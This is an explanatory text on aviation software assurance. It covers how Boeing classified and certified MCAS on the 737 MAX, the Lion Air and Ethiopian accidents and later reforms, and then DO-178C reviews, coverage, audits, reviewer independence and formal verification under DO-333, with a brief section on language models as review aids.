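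### How Boeing classified MCAS

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in redesigned housings, and together these tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wings and the oncoming air). This abnormal pitching would have broken an FAA rule on stall behaviour, according to *Candidate Software Process Flaws for the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm* (2020). Boeing's remedy included software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

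MCAS pushed the nose down only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor showed a high angle of attack. The pilot could stop or reverse this with switches on the control wheel. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. In a fact sheet for a reform bill, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) wrote that relying on a single sensor contradicted long-standing engineering principles and an FAA requirement.

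Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major, even if it moved the stabiliser as far as MCAS could. Its engineers assumed that pilots would readily notice the movement, counter it with the normal controls and act at once to remove the extra force on the control column. They also assumed that, if the movement continued, pilots would recognise a "runaway stabiliser" and follow the memorised procedure. The NTSB found these assumptions consistent with FAA guidance. The rating made MCAS's reliance on a single sensor much easier to justify, because the absolute ban on single failures applies only to catastrophic conditions.

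The FAA invited experts from NASA and nine other aviation authorities to examine the certification with its own staff, and they reported their findings in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Boeing had rated an MCAS failure in less common flight conditions as hazardous, which limited its probability to 10⁻⁷. Boeing then multiplied the probability of the failure by 10⁻³, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be flying in those conditions, so the system's own failure probability only had to be 10⁻⁴ or lower. The reviewers objected that the 10⁻³ figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests and was not meant for reliability calculations.

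Even the first step of the assessment, saying what the function is, was open to dispute. The reviewers could not rule out that MCAS and related functions were a stall protection system, which under FAA guidance should not activate because of a single failure. This classification affected how much protection the design needed against a faulty sensor. *Candidate Software Process Flaws* treats it as very plausible that Boeing did not intend MCAS as stall protection, but mainly because Boeing repeatedly said so.

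### The four-second assumption

Under FAA guidance, test pilots waited before correcting a simulated malfunction, typically one second to recognise it and three to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that applicants had come to use these figures as a design assumption about airline pilots. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, or just over one degree in four seconds, which Boeing considered manageable.

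The reviewers found no studies that supported the four-second figure. The three-second reaction time went back at least to 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. Test pilots also know which failure is coming, which airline pilots do not. A NASA study of active airline pilots had found substantially longer reaction times, even for events they expected.

In a Boeing simulator, a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and considered the result "catastrophic", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). At 0.27 degrees per second, the stabiliser moves 2.7 degrees in ten seconds, two and a half times as far as in four seconds. One pilot's result can't show how often airline crews would be that slow, but it gave Boeing enough evidence that the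 four-second assumption was unsafe to use without further tests.

The simulator tests behind the major rating were also too easy. Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have done, but did not simulate the faulty sensor that might trigger it. In a real aircraft, that fault would make the control column shake to warn of a stall and produce alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The tests therefore did not show how pilots would respond to several problems at once, as the accident crews had to.

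### More authority without a new assessment

Boeing originally designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. In March 2016, after finding unacceptable stall behaviour at low speed, it extended the function to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. The maximum stabiliser movement per MCAS activation rose from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5.

According to the NTSB, pilots re-evaluated the preliminary hazard assessments in a motion simulator and left the severity class unchanged. But the international reviewers found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C of its requirements. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case, so it did not update the safety assessment.

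Boeing also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the crew would return the aircraft to balance each time. This made the assumption about pilots more important, since the imbalance could build up over successive activations if the crew did not fully correct it.

A separate analysis of failure combinations might have caught the problem. Boeing had examined only what it considered the worst case for the angle-of-attack sensors, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave wrong readings. It had already rated that case catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. But MCAS had made a less severe case, wrong readings from one sensor, much more dangerous. The sensors had not changed from the previous 737, and the rules for modified aircraft focused on changed parts and the areas those changes affected.

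### The two accidents

On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's control column began to shake at take-off. After the crew retracted the flaps, the automatic flight-control function MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew reversed the movement, but MCAS activated again, and this cycle repeated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew did not fully counter the last few activations, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

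A different crew had survived the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. According to the House committee, a third pilot riding in the cockpit recognised the problem and told them to cut electrical power to the stabiliser.

On 10 March 2019, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read about 59 degrees higher than the right. The captain only partly reversed the first MCAS activation. The crew then used the cut-off switches, as Boeing had assumed they would, but the aircraft was still out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the column. The flight data suggest that they later restored power to the electric trim, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

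The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed". Comparing the two sensors' readings would have revealed the fault on both flights without relying on anyone's reaction.

### What the FAA knew

The FAA knew about MCAS, but its staff saw the information in pieces. Boeing described the function across several documents, many of them revised from papers for the previous 737. The FAA received the hazard assessment too late to influence the design, and only as a summary that left out important assumptions. The FAA board responsible for pilot training also did not fully know about MCAS, because it was removed from the draft crew manual.

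The FAA at first kept the review of MCAS safety documents for itself, then delegated it to Boeing's certification unit. That unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, only 24 of them engineers. The reviewers found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees and believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

They also thought that fully informed FAA engineers would probably have required an issue paper, because MCAS used the stabiliser for a new purpose, changing how the control column felt to the pilot. The resulting discussion would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that the pilot moves with the column.

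The House committee's majority staff went further, blaming poor transparency at Boeing and "regulatory capture" at the FAA. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reported that the staff accused Boeing of withholding crucial information, and that the committee's Republicans called the staff's report "partisan". The NTSB and the international reviewers had found the pilot assumptions faulty a year earlier, so that conclusion does not depend on the committee.

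Boeing and the FAA suggested that the aircraft had complied with the regulations, and the committee took this as evidence that the regulations were inadequate. The international reviewers found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the process for modified aircraft, but asked the FAA to re-examine compliance with several rules, including those on stall tests.

### Reforms since the accidents

The first reforms changed the aircraft. The FAA's preliminary summary of the return to service listed the single sensor and the repeated MCAS commands as the first two safety issues. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020 and required simulator training for its pilots.

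In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, and the FAA to approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf. The FAA must also check assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates safety findings on critical design features.

In 2024 the FAA also updated its system safety rule and guidance for large aeroplanes, a change the international reviewers had asked it to speed up. The same year, it adopted a requirement that manufacturers run a formal system for finding and managing safety risks. Existing manufacturers have until 2027 to put this system in place.

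Some reforms remain incomplete. The 2020 Act required new airliner types to have a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022, but Congress then exempted the last two versions of the 737 MAX in exchange for other safety improvements. In February 2024, an expert panel created under the Act found that Boeing's structure still made it possible to retaliate against employees who act for the FAA. The NTSB also asked the FAA to develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilot responses. It is unconfirmed whether the FAA has finished that work, which matters most for the next aircraft that relies on a pilot to contain a failure.

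### Could formal verification have caught the error?

A proof that the MCAS code met its written requirements would not have prevented the accidents. According to *Software is infrastructure* (2025), MCAS performed as designed, and the flaw was in the design and its integration. The software was required to push the nose down when the sensor showed a high angle of attack, and it did. A proof would have succeeded both before and after Boeing extended the function to low speeds.

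A formal model of the whole system might have exposed more. Engineers could have modelled the sensor, MCAS, the stabiliser and the pilot, and specified that no single sensor fault can move the stabiliser so far that the pilot cannot hold the nose up with the column. A model checker would then have looked for a violation in every sequence of events the model allows.

Suppose the sensor sticks at a high reading and MCAS moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees. The pilot reverses 1.5 degrees and releases the switch. Five seconds later MCAS moves it another 2.5 degrees. Each round leaves the aircraft one degree further out of trim, and after a few rounds the pilot can no longer hold the nose up with the column. The tool could find this sequence quickly if the model allowed a pilot to reverse only part of the movement.

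With Boeing's assumption in the model, the modelled pilot would restore the balance every time and the tool would prove the aircraft safe, repeating the original mistake. But a formal model would have made the assumption easier to find and challenge. Boeing recorded its assumptions in coordination sheets, separately from the requirements, and the international reviewers saw no clear process for checking that the assumptions stayed valid. With a formal model, a reviewer could have changed the assumption and rerun the analysis. Engineers could also have rerun it when they increased MCAS's authority, though a team that saw no need to update the safety assessment might not have done so.

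There were other errors that neither kind of proof could have caught. Only tests with ordinary airline pilots can show whether a crew will recognise a runaway stabiliser while the column shakes and several alerts appear. Someone also had to decide that the sensor property was worth proving, and the "major" severity rating gave engineers less reason to do so.

*Software is infrastructure* claims only that, with a stronger safety culture, formal methods could have helped Boeing specify and check redundancy, failure modes and the interface with the pilot. The effort would not have been prohibitive. In *Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System*, Brat, Bushnell and colleagues (2015) spent several person-months applying formal verification to a commercial aircraft control system of realistic size and complexity. They first had to work with specialists to remove ambiguities from the requirements.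 For MCAS, that work could have prompted someone to ask whether "high angle of attack" meant the aircraft's true angle or the reading from one sensor.

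## Reviewing and auditing the development work

Once the hazard assessment has produced requirements and an assurance level, a software team writes the program and other people check it. DO-178C, the software standard, distinguishes between reviews, analyses and tests. In a review, a person reads a document or some code, often with a checklist, and judges whether it is right. AdaCore, which sells programming tools for critical software, quotes the standard as saying that reviews provide "a qualitative assessment of correctness". In an analysis, an engineer produces a result that a colleague could reproduce, such as the longest time a routine can take to run. In a test, someone runs the program.

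DO-178C sets objectives and suggests activities for meeting them. *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study of the reasoning behind the standard, notes that an applicant may replace these activities with others if the authority agrees (Holloway and Graydon, 2018).

### Following one requirement from system to test

Suppose an aircraft lands itself using two radio altimeters, which measure its height above the ground. The system requirement is that the landing system must switch to a backup height source, if one is available, when the two heights differ by more than 20 feet for at least half a second or when either altimeter reports a fault.

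The software team first turns the system requirement into high-level requirements, which describe what the software must do but not how. A reviewer compares them with the system requirement and might notice that one gives the limit in feet while another gives heights in metres. The reviewer also has to judge whether the requirements are "accurate", a word that, according to Holloway and Graydon, DO-178C does not define.

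The team may add a requirement that has no counterpart at system level. For example, it might decide that the software should stay on the backup source until touchdown to avoid switching back and forth. DO-178C calls this a derived requirement, and the team must send it to the engineers responsible for the safety assessment, because a sensible choice for the software could create a new hazard. In this example, that could happen if the backup failed after the switch.

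The low-level requirements come next and are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from. Suppose the draft requires the software to compare the heights every 50 milliseconds and switch after ten differences in a row. A reviewer should reject this, because ten readings span only nine intervals, or 450 milliseconds. The software needs eleven readings to cover half a second.

A programmer then writes the code, and a reviewer compares it with the corrected low-level requirements. The reviewer checks whether the counter returns to zero when the heights agree again and whether a difference of exactly 20 feet counts as a disagreement. Testers then write test cases from the requirements and run them on the finished program. They try differences of 19, 20 and 21 feet, disagreements lasting ten and eleven readings, and abnormal inputs such as an altimeter that sends no data.

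| Item checked | Main question | Who may check it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level requirements | Do they comply with the system requirements, and are they accurate and consistent? | Levels A and B: someone other than the author. Levels C and D: the author may do it | Verification results |
| Low-level requirements | Do they comply with the high-level requirements, and are they accurate and consistent? | Levels A and B: someone other than the author. Level C: the author may do it. Level D: no check required | Verification results |
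| Source code | Does it comply with the low-level requirements? | As for low-level requirements | Verification results |
| Finished program | Do tests show that it complies with the low-level requirements? | As for low-level requirements | Test cases and procedures, test results, trace data |

Trace data link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Engineers can follow the links forwards from the requirements to find any that nobody implemented, and backwards from the code to find functions that no requirement calls for. But a link shows only that someone connected two items. In the altimeter example, the faulty requirement for ten readings would have been properly linked to the half-second rule, and a reviewer had to read both to find the mistake.

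### How many objectives apply at each level

Rapita Systems, which sells software verification tools, gives these totals for DO-178C:

| Assurance level | Objectives | Objectives requiring independence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 33 |
| B | 69 | 21 |
| C | 62 | 8 |
| D | 26 | 5 |
| E | 0 | 0 |

Holloway and Graydon's study supports the differences between levels B and C. It lists seven objectives that first apply at level B: three on whether the software suits the computer it will run on, three on whether engineers can verify it, and one on test coverage. It also lists 13 objectives that require independence at level B but not at level C, which matches the increase from 8 to 21.

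The totals for independence are less certain. Other commonly reproduced tables give 30, 18, 5 and 2, three fewer than Rapita's at every level. Rapita does not explain its count, but it may have included the three objectives about dealing with the authority, which are the same from level D to level A.

The largest step is from level D to level C, which adds 36 objectives. At level D, the applicant must show that the high-level requirements are right and that the finished program meets them. From level C upwards, reviewers also examine the low-level requirements, the software architecture and the source code. The step from C to B adds few objectives, but many more checks need a second person.

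### What structural coverage reveals

Testers write test cases from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those cases exercised. This measurement, called structural coverage, becomes stricter as the assurance level rises. For example, the altimeter software switches to the backup if one is available and either the heights disagree or an altimeter reports a fault. Four tests of that decision are enough to show how the coverage requirements differ between levels.

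| Test | Heights disagree | Fault reported | Backup available | Software switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | No |

Level C requires statement coverage, which means that the tests run every statement at least once. Test 1 alone could achieve this because it makes the software switch. Level B adds decision coverage, so the tests must also make the decision come out both true and false. Tests 1 and 2 together achieve this, although neither involves a reported fault.

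Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests showing that each input can change the result by itself. Tests 1 and 2 show this for the disagreement, tests 2 and 3 for the fault report, and tests 1 and 4 for the backup. A decision with ten separate inputs needs at least 11 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

If the tests don't run part of the code, engineers have to find out why. The testers may have missed a case, the code may do something useful that is missing from the requirements, or it may be left over from an earlier version, in which case the team should usually remove it. If engineers instead write a test from the code itself just to make it run, they raise the coverage figure without checking whether the code meets its requirements.

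Coverage can't reveal code that the programmer forgot to write. If the programmer had left out the fault report, the decision would depend only on the disagreement and the backup. Tests 1, 2 and 4 would then give full MC/DC, even though the software ignored a broken altimeter. A test written from the requirement about faults would catch the mistake.

### The four stages of involvement

The applicant's quality assurance staff check that the team follows its own plans. The authority then audits the work itself or delegates the audits to designees. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2011), written for the previous version of the standard, set out four reviews, which engineers call stages of involvement.

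The first stage takes place when the team has finished its initial plans. Auditors read the plans for development, verification, configuration management and quality assurance, and judge whether following them would meet every objective. They also check the safety assessment and the assurance level, because a mistake in either would affect all the later work.

The second stage normally happens once at least half of the requirements, design and code are complete. Auditors choose some system requirements and follow them down to the code, much as in the altimeter example. They also look at problem reports and records of who reviewed what. The third stage comes when at least half of the verification work is complete. It covers test cases, results, coverage and control of the test equipment.

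The fourth stage takes place after the team has built the final version. Auditors check that the team has dealt with earlier problems and that the documents describe the version that will fly. According to Rapita Systems, auditors may also ask to watch the team build the software.

The FAA told its team leaders to contact the applicant at least six weeks before an on-site audit and to obtain the software plans at least ten working days before it. The team needed someone who understood software engineering and someone who knew the system's safety assessment. Auditors recorded the version of every document they examined. They had to separate findings, which are failures to meet an objective, from observations, which are suggestions that the applicant may ignore.

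The auditors examine only a sample. If they check 50 trace links chosen at random and 10 per cent of all the links are wrong, the chance that they see no errors is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. If only 1 per cent are wrong, the chance is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent. Audits are therefore good at identifying teams that work badly, but they often miss the rare mistakes of a team that works well, which its own reviewers have to find.

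### Signs of a failing project

The 2011 guidelines included a scoring sheet to help the FAA decide how closely to watch a project. A company lost points if it managed its subcontractors badly, had never certified aircraft software, or had software problems in more than a quarter of its products. New technology and complicated designs also lowered the score, as did designees who were overworked or had little independence. A level A project that scored below 130 out of a possible 212 received the highest level of FAA involvement.

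The conditions for starting each audit also suggest warning signs to watch for during a project. One is a team writing code from requirements that nobody has reviewed. Another is trace links created just before the auditors arrive, since the programmers could not have used them while working. Test results are hard to trust if nobody recorded the version of the software or the test equipment. A growing number of unresolved problem reports may mean that the team is changing the program faster than it can check the changes.

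The FAA later dropped the fixed set of four reviews. FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2017) removed part of the review chapter "to allow flexibility in conducting software reviews", and *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018) left the number of reviews, "if any", to depend on factors such as the assurance level, the novelty of the design and the applicant's experience. This lets the agency concentrate on risky projects, but it makes the initial judgement about risk more important. The 737 MAX illustrates the danger of delegating oversight of a novel function that the authority does not fully understand.

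### Evidence from aircraft in service

Certified software has a good safety record, and the errors that did cause trouble often came from the requirements. In workshop slides, Rushby (2016), a computer scientist at SRI International, attributed several problems to faults in the requirements rather than the implementation. The problems with MCAS on the 737 MAX also came from its requirements. One would expect this pattern if reviews and tests are good at checking a program against its requirements but less good at checking the requirements themselves.

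Coding and design errors sometimes survive review. In August 2005, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 pitched up without a command from the crew while climbing from Perth. Australian investigators found that a software error had allowed a navigation unit to use data from an accelerometer that the unit had already identified as faulty. The crew regained control and returned to the airport.

The operating record can't prove that the software meets the one-in-a-billion target. Reaching 95 per cent confidence would require three billion hours without a failure, which would take 300 years for a fleet of 2,500 aircraft each flying 4,000 hours a year. Pilots and backup systems also prevent some software failures from becoming accidents, so a low accident rate does not necessarily mean a low software failure rate.

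It is also hard to tell how much credit the standard deserves, because nearly all airliner software has followed some version of it, leaving no comparable aircraft without it. The companies involved also employ experienced engineers and tend to change proven designs slowly. Rushby wrote in his slides, "We don't really know why DO-178B worked", and concluded that nobody can easily predict whether it will keep working as aircraft become more autonomous and development methods change.

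### How many defects inspections find

Studies have measured the detection rates of inspections, although mostly for ordinary software. In 1976, Michael Fagan of IBM reported that inspections had found 82 per cent of the errors discovered during the development of one business program. His field report had no comparison group. It also left out errors that nobody had discovered, so the true rate was probably lower.

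A controlled experiment avoids that problem by using programs whose faults the researchers already know. Victor Basili and Richard Selby published one in 1987 that compared reading code with two kinds of testing. In it, 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students looked for faults in small programs. The professionals found more faults by reading than by either kind of testing, while the students' results were mixed.

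How reviewers read a document also seems to affect how many faults they find. In 1995, Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Basili gave 48 graduate students requirements documents with known faults. Students told to look for a particular class of fault found more than students given a general checklist, who did no better than students given no method. Some later replications did not find the same advantage. The result still casts doubt on certification reviews, because aviation reviewers often use general checklists.

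In a 2001 summary of the research, Barry Boehm and Victor Basili reported that peer reviews catch between 31 and 93 per cent of defects, with a median of around 60 per cent. An experienced avionics engineer who knows the system may find more defects than a student, but may also have more code to read and less time to read it. None of these studies measured reviews of level A aircraft software.

### Why a second reviewer may help less than expected

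If two reviewers each miss 30 per cent of the defects and their misses are independent, the share that both miss is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, or 9 per cent. A third reviewer with the same miss rate would reduce it to 2.7 per cent. Under the assumption of independence, adding reviewers looks like an easy way to reach very high reliability.

However, some defects are hard for everyone. Suppose that 20 per cent of the defects come from an ambiguous requirement that both reviewers misread, so neither finds any of them. Each reviewer misses one in eight of the remaining defects, which is another 10 per cent of the total. Each still misses 30 per cent overall, but the share that both miss is now:

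0.2 + 0.8 × (1/8)² = 0.2125

In this example, the second reviewer reduces the share of missed defects from 30 per cent to 21 per cent. It would fall to 9 per cent only if all defects were equally hard to find. A third reviewer would barely help, because nearly all the remaining defects come from a requirement that everyone misreads. In general, if two equally good reviewers work separately, the share of defects that both miss is the square of the average miss rate plus the variance in miss rate between defects.

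Reviewers can make the same mistakes as developers, much as John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that people who wrote separate versions of one program made some of the same mistakes. DO-178C's independence rule does not solve this problem. Ansys' *What is DO-178C* defines independence as a check by someone who did not produce the item. This helps catch slips the developer overlooked, but the checker may have the same training and work from the same flawed document. A reviewer from another field, such as a pilot or a sensor specialist, may add more than another programmer.

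### The argument that DO-178C leaves out

Critics object that DO-178C lists what an applicant must do without explaining why doing it makes an aircraft safe. Without that explanation, it is hard to know which objectives matter most, or whether a new method is a good substitute for an old one. Michael Holloway and Patrick Graydon responded by reconstructing the argument from the text of the standard, using its own wording where possible and avoiding guesses about reasons it did not give.

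At level D, the reconstructed argument has two main steps: the high-level requirements correctly express the system requirements, and the finished program correctly implements the high-level requirements. The program therefore meets the system requirements. To conclude that it is also safe, the argument assumes that a separate safety process has supplied the right system requirements and that the software team sends derived requirements back to that process.

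DO-178C treats correct software and safe software as equivalent only when the requirements already contain everything needed for safety. This answers the complaint that the standard confuses the two.

A second argument gives reasons for trusting the evidence. It covers planning, configuration management, quality assurance, dealings with the authority and checks on the verification work. At higher levels, the study also includes low-level requirements and structural coverage in this argument. These don't change what the software must do, but they increase confidence that it does so.

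DO-178C rarely explains why a particular group of objectives is enough, so Holloway and Graydon often had to write little more in their reconstruction than that meeting the objectives is sufficient. They report that the committee that wrote the standard broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed but not on why, and agreed even less on why an objective should apply at one level and not another. They also found that no objective directly requires anyone to show that the software requirements are complete.

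The study therefore only partly answers the critics. It shows that the standard has a reasonable overall argument, but not that 26 objectives are enough for level D or 71 for level A. Holloway and Graydon think the supporting steps can be judged only with the documents from a real project, and they see this as supporting the FAA's practice of approving software only as part of a specific product. The FAA used their work when drafting a short set of "overarching properties", which might eventually provide another route to approval.

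### Tools that assist reviewers

Software already does some of the routine work, such as finding missing trace links and measuring coverage. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) proposes automating more of it for learned components at level D. Its test case is a neural network that identifies military and civilian vehicles from a surveillance aircraft.

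In this method, automated tools check the data for gaps and test the network on blurred, noisy or partly hidden images. People review the documents, how uncertain cases are handled and how easily operators can use the system. The method scores both kinds of result and combines the scores into a weighted total out of 100. A total of 90 or more counts as "optimal assurance", and anything below 60 as "insufficient".

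The checks were useful because they found that some images had no record of the lighting or weather, the network performed worse on noisy images, and operators had trouble interpreting its decisions in fast-changing situations. The single score is less useful because a good result in one area can hide a bad one in another. If four processes have equal weight and score 95, 95, 95 and 45, the total is 82.5, which counts as "strong assurance" even though one process is well below the minimum. Under DO-178C, an applicant can't make up for a missed objective by doing better on the others. The study also provides no evidence that a higher score means fewer failures in flight, and the team had only partly implemented the method.

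Language models could also help with conventional software. An engineer can give a model a requirement and the code that implements it, and ask it to find differences between them. In its September 2026 conference paper, which is a contribution to discussion and not a rule, EASA suggested that AI tools used by approved organisations may not need qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". Qualification means showing that a tool is reliable enough for the job. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without such a check, EASA wants the tool qualified to a level that matches the risk.

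The condition is easy to meet for some tasks. If a language model drafts a test case, an engineer can compare the whole test with the requirement. The condition is much harder to meet when the model's output lists no defects. An engineer can check every problem the model lists, but that does not show whether the list is complete. Fully verifying a report of no defects requires repeating the review, so the tool may improve the review but can't replace it.

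Using an AI model can make the review worse if the engineer relies on it to find the defects. Suppose the engineer misses 30 per cent of defects and the model misses 40 per cent. If they work separately and their misses are independent, together they miss 12 per cent. If the engineer checks only the passages the model flags, together they miss at least 40 per cent. Using the same model to write and review the code adds another risk, because the same misreading of a requirement may affect both. A company can reduce these problems by having the engineer finish and record the review before seeing the model's report.

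## Replacing reviews and tests with proofs in conventional software

Checking critical software usually costs more than writing it. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, report that aviation projects can spend up to seven times more on verification than on other development activities. Partly for this reason, the committee that revised the software standard added a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, in late 2011. An applicant who follows it can claim credit for a proof, which means the authority accepts the proof as meeting an objective that would otherwise need a review or a test.

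Airbus had already obtained such credit for the A380 under the previous standard, which mentioned formal methods only as a possible alternative. Persuading the authorities was apparently "not a trivial matter", according to the slides *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011). Later applicants can work from the agreed terms in DO-333.

### What a proof can take over

An applicant can use proofs for a few objectives or for most of them. While the supplement was still a draft, Brown, Delseny and colleagues went through the DO-178 checks one by one in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*.

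| Check | What formal methods can do | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the level above | Prove that the code satisfies the low-level requirements, or that these satisfy the high-level ones | Reviewing derived requirements, which have nothing above them to satisfy |
| Accuracy and consistency | Remove ambiguity and find contradictions | Reviewing whether the formal statement matches the English one |
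| Compatibility with the target computer | Find conflicts with a formal description of the computer | Making sure the description fits the hardware |
| Conformance to standards | Check the notation automatically | Reviewing any rule that a tool can't check |
| Traceability | Prove that each item is needed to satisfy something above it | Tracing requirements that exist only in English |
| Tests of the finished program | Replace some tests against requirements, and calculate the longest running time and the memory needed | Testing on the target computer |

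The last row shows the biggest change, because testing had been the only accepted way to verify the finished program. Brown and colleagues thought proofs could not replace all testing and expected some of it to stay mandatory. A proof about a program does not cover a slow memory chip or a badly wired connector, so the applicant still has to run the software on the computer that will fly.

Most proofs also concern source code, while the aircraft runs the machine code that a compiler produces from it. The applicant must therefore show that whatever was true of the source is still true after compilation. Moy and Ledinot write that companies rarely qualify the compiler, because of the effort. Companies instead restrict the programming language and the compiler settings so that engineers can match the machine code to the source, and then examine any machine code that doesn't match.

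### Three ways to prove one property

DO-333 recognises three families of method: theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation. A small invented example shows how they differ. In each cycle, a flight-control routine receives a target angle for the elevator and calculates a new command. Targets and commands lie between −20 and +20 degrees. To protect the tail from sudden loads, one requirement is that the command never changes by more than 2 degrees from one cycle to the next. With c for the new command and p for the previous one, this becomes:

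□ (|c − p| ≤ 2)

The box means "at every moment from now on", and the vertical bars mean the size of the difference, whatever its sign.

The routine compares the target, t, with p. If t is more than 2 degrees higher, the new command is p + 2. If it is more than 2 degrees lower, the command is p − 2. Otherwise the command is t. But the programmer has added an exception for the cycle when the autopilot engages, in which the routine copies the target straight to the command. A tester who always engages the autopilot with the target close to the current command won't notice anything wrong.

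In theorem proving, an engineer writes a contract for the routine that states what must be true before and after it runs. The tool turns the contract and the code into logical statements and tries to prove each one. It proves the three ordinary cases easily, but for the exception it can't prove that t and p are within 2 degrees of each other whenever the autopilot has just engaged. The engineer then has to work out whether the code is wrong or the contract leaves out a fact that would complete the proof, for example that another routine always lines up the target before engagement.

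A model checker explores every state that a model of the software can reach. If the model uses steps of a tenth of a degree, t and p have 401 possible values each. Since the autopilot may or may not have just engaged, there are 321,602 combinations in total, which a computer can search easily. When the property fails, the tool returns a counterexample in which the command is 0, the target is 15, the autopilot engages, and the next command is 15. An engineer can replay this and see the fault. With 32-bit numbers, however, there are far too many combinations to search one by one. Many tools can treat large groups of states together, but a complicated model may still exceed their capacity, in which case they produce no answer.

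Abstract interpretation analyzes the program using ranges instead of individual values. Here it finds that a target between −20 and +20 can replace a previous command anywhere in the same range, a jump of up to 40 degrees, and it raises an alarm at that line. A simple version would raise a false alarm even after the programmer removed the exception, because it would record that c and p both lie between about −20 and +20, but not that the routine calculated c from p. More elaborate versions track how variables are related, but need more computation.

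This makes abstract interpretation better suited to general faults, such as numbers too large to store or reads beyond the end of a table, which can be detected without writing a contract. Moy and Ledinot mention Astrée, a tool whose developers kept false alarms down by designing it for a narrow class of software.

### The conditions for credit

Brown and colleagues call a method sound if it never "proves" something false, and the applicant must justify the soundness of every method used. A sound method can earn credit even if it fails to prove something true. The notation must also have a precise mathematical meaning, and the applicant must describe and justify each assumption. In the elevator example, the proof assumes that targets stay between −20 and +20 degrees, so someone must show that the software supplying them respects those limits.

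If the requirement began as an English sentence, a reviewer has to confirm that the formal version is at least as strict. For the 2-degree rule, a formal limit of 1.5 degrees per cycle would be safe. The proof would succeed just as easily with a limit of 2.5 degrees, which would be too loose.

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests exercised, so it has no meaning for a proof. DO-333 replaces it with four activities. In the first, the applicant shows that every requirement has a proof and that every assumption behind each proof has been checked.

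The requirements must also be complete, giving an output for every input condition and the conditions for every output. If the elevator requirements covered targets more than 2 degrees away and less than 2 degrees away, a tool could detect that they omit a target exactly 2 degrees away. But if the requirements never mentioned losing the target signal, the tool could not detect that omission. Moy and Ledinot acknowledge that formal methods can't detect all missing requirements. According to Brown and colleagues, an applicant who can't demonstrate completeness has to go back to measuring structural coverage.

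The applicant then checks the data flow. If the elevator command depends on cabin temperature, either a requirement is missing or the code is wrong. Finally, the applicant looks for code that no requirement calls for, including code that can never run. DO-333 leaves this last search to review or non-formal analysis. To be sound, a formal tool would have to find every such piece of code, and it would then raise too many false alarms to be usable.

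### Qualifying the proof tool

Engineers have to qualify a tool if they rely on its output without checking it. DO-330, published alongside DO-178C, describes how to do this and defines five qualification levels, with level 1 the strictest. The level depends on what an error in the tool could cause. A flight code generator can introduce an error into the aircraft's software, so it needs level 1 qualification for level A software unless people verify its output.

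A proof tool can fail to reveal an error but can't insert one, so it usually needs only level 5. At that level, the applicant specifies what the tool must do on the project and tests that it does it. For software at assurance levels A and B, the requirement rises to level 4 if the applicant also uses the proof result to drop another precaution, such as code that guards against division by zero when a proof shows that it can't happen. Level 4 also requires evidence about how the tool was developed.

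So a prover that replaces a large body of testing on level A software may itself have passed only a modest set of tests. Those tests can show that the prover catches planted errors in sample programs, but not that it is sound for every program. One way to reduce the risk is to have the prover write out its proof for a second program to check. Brown and colleagues note that checking a finished proof automatically is usually trivial, so the checker can be much smaller than the prover and people can examine it more thoroughly.

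Few companies had tried to qualify formal tools when NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* addressed the problem. Between 2014 and 2016, NASA funded two studies of whether qualification was feasible. Kestrel Technology led one. In the other, the avionics company Rockwell Collins worked with the University of Iowa to simulate the qualification of a model checker called Kind 2. The studies produced reports and sample documents for others to follow, but neither led to an authority's decision on a real aircraft.

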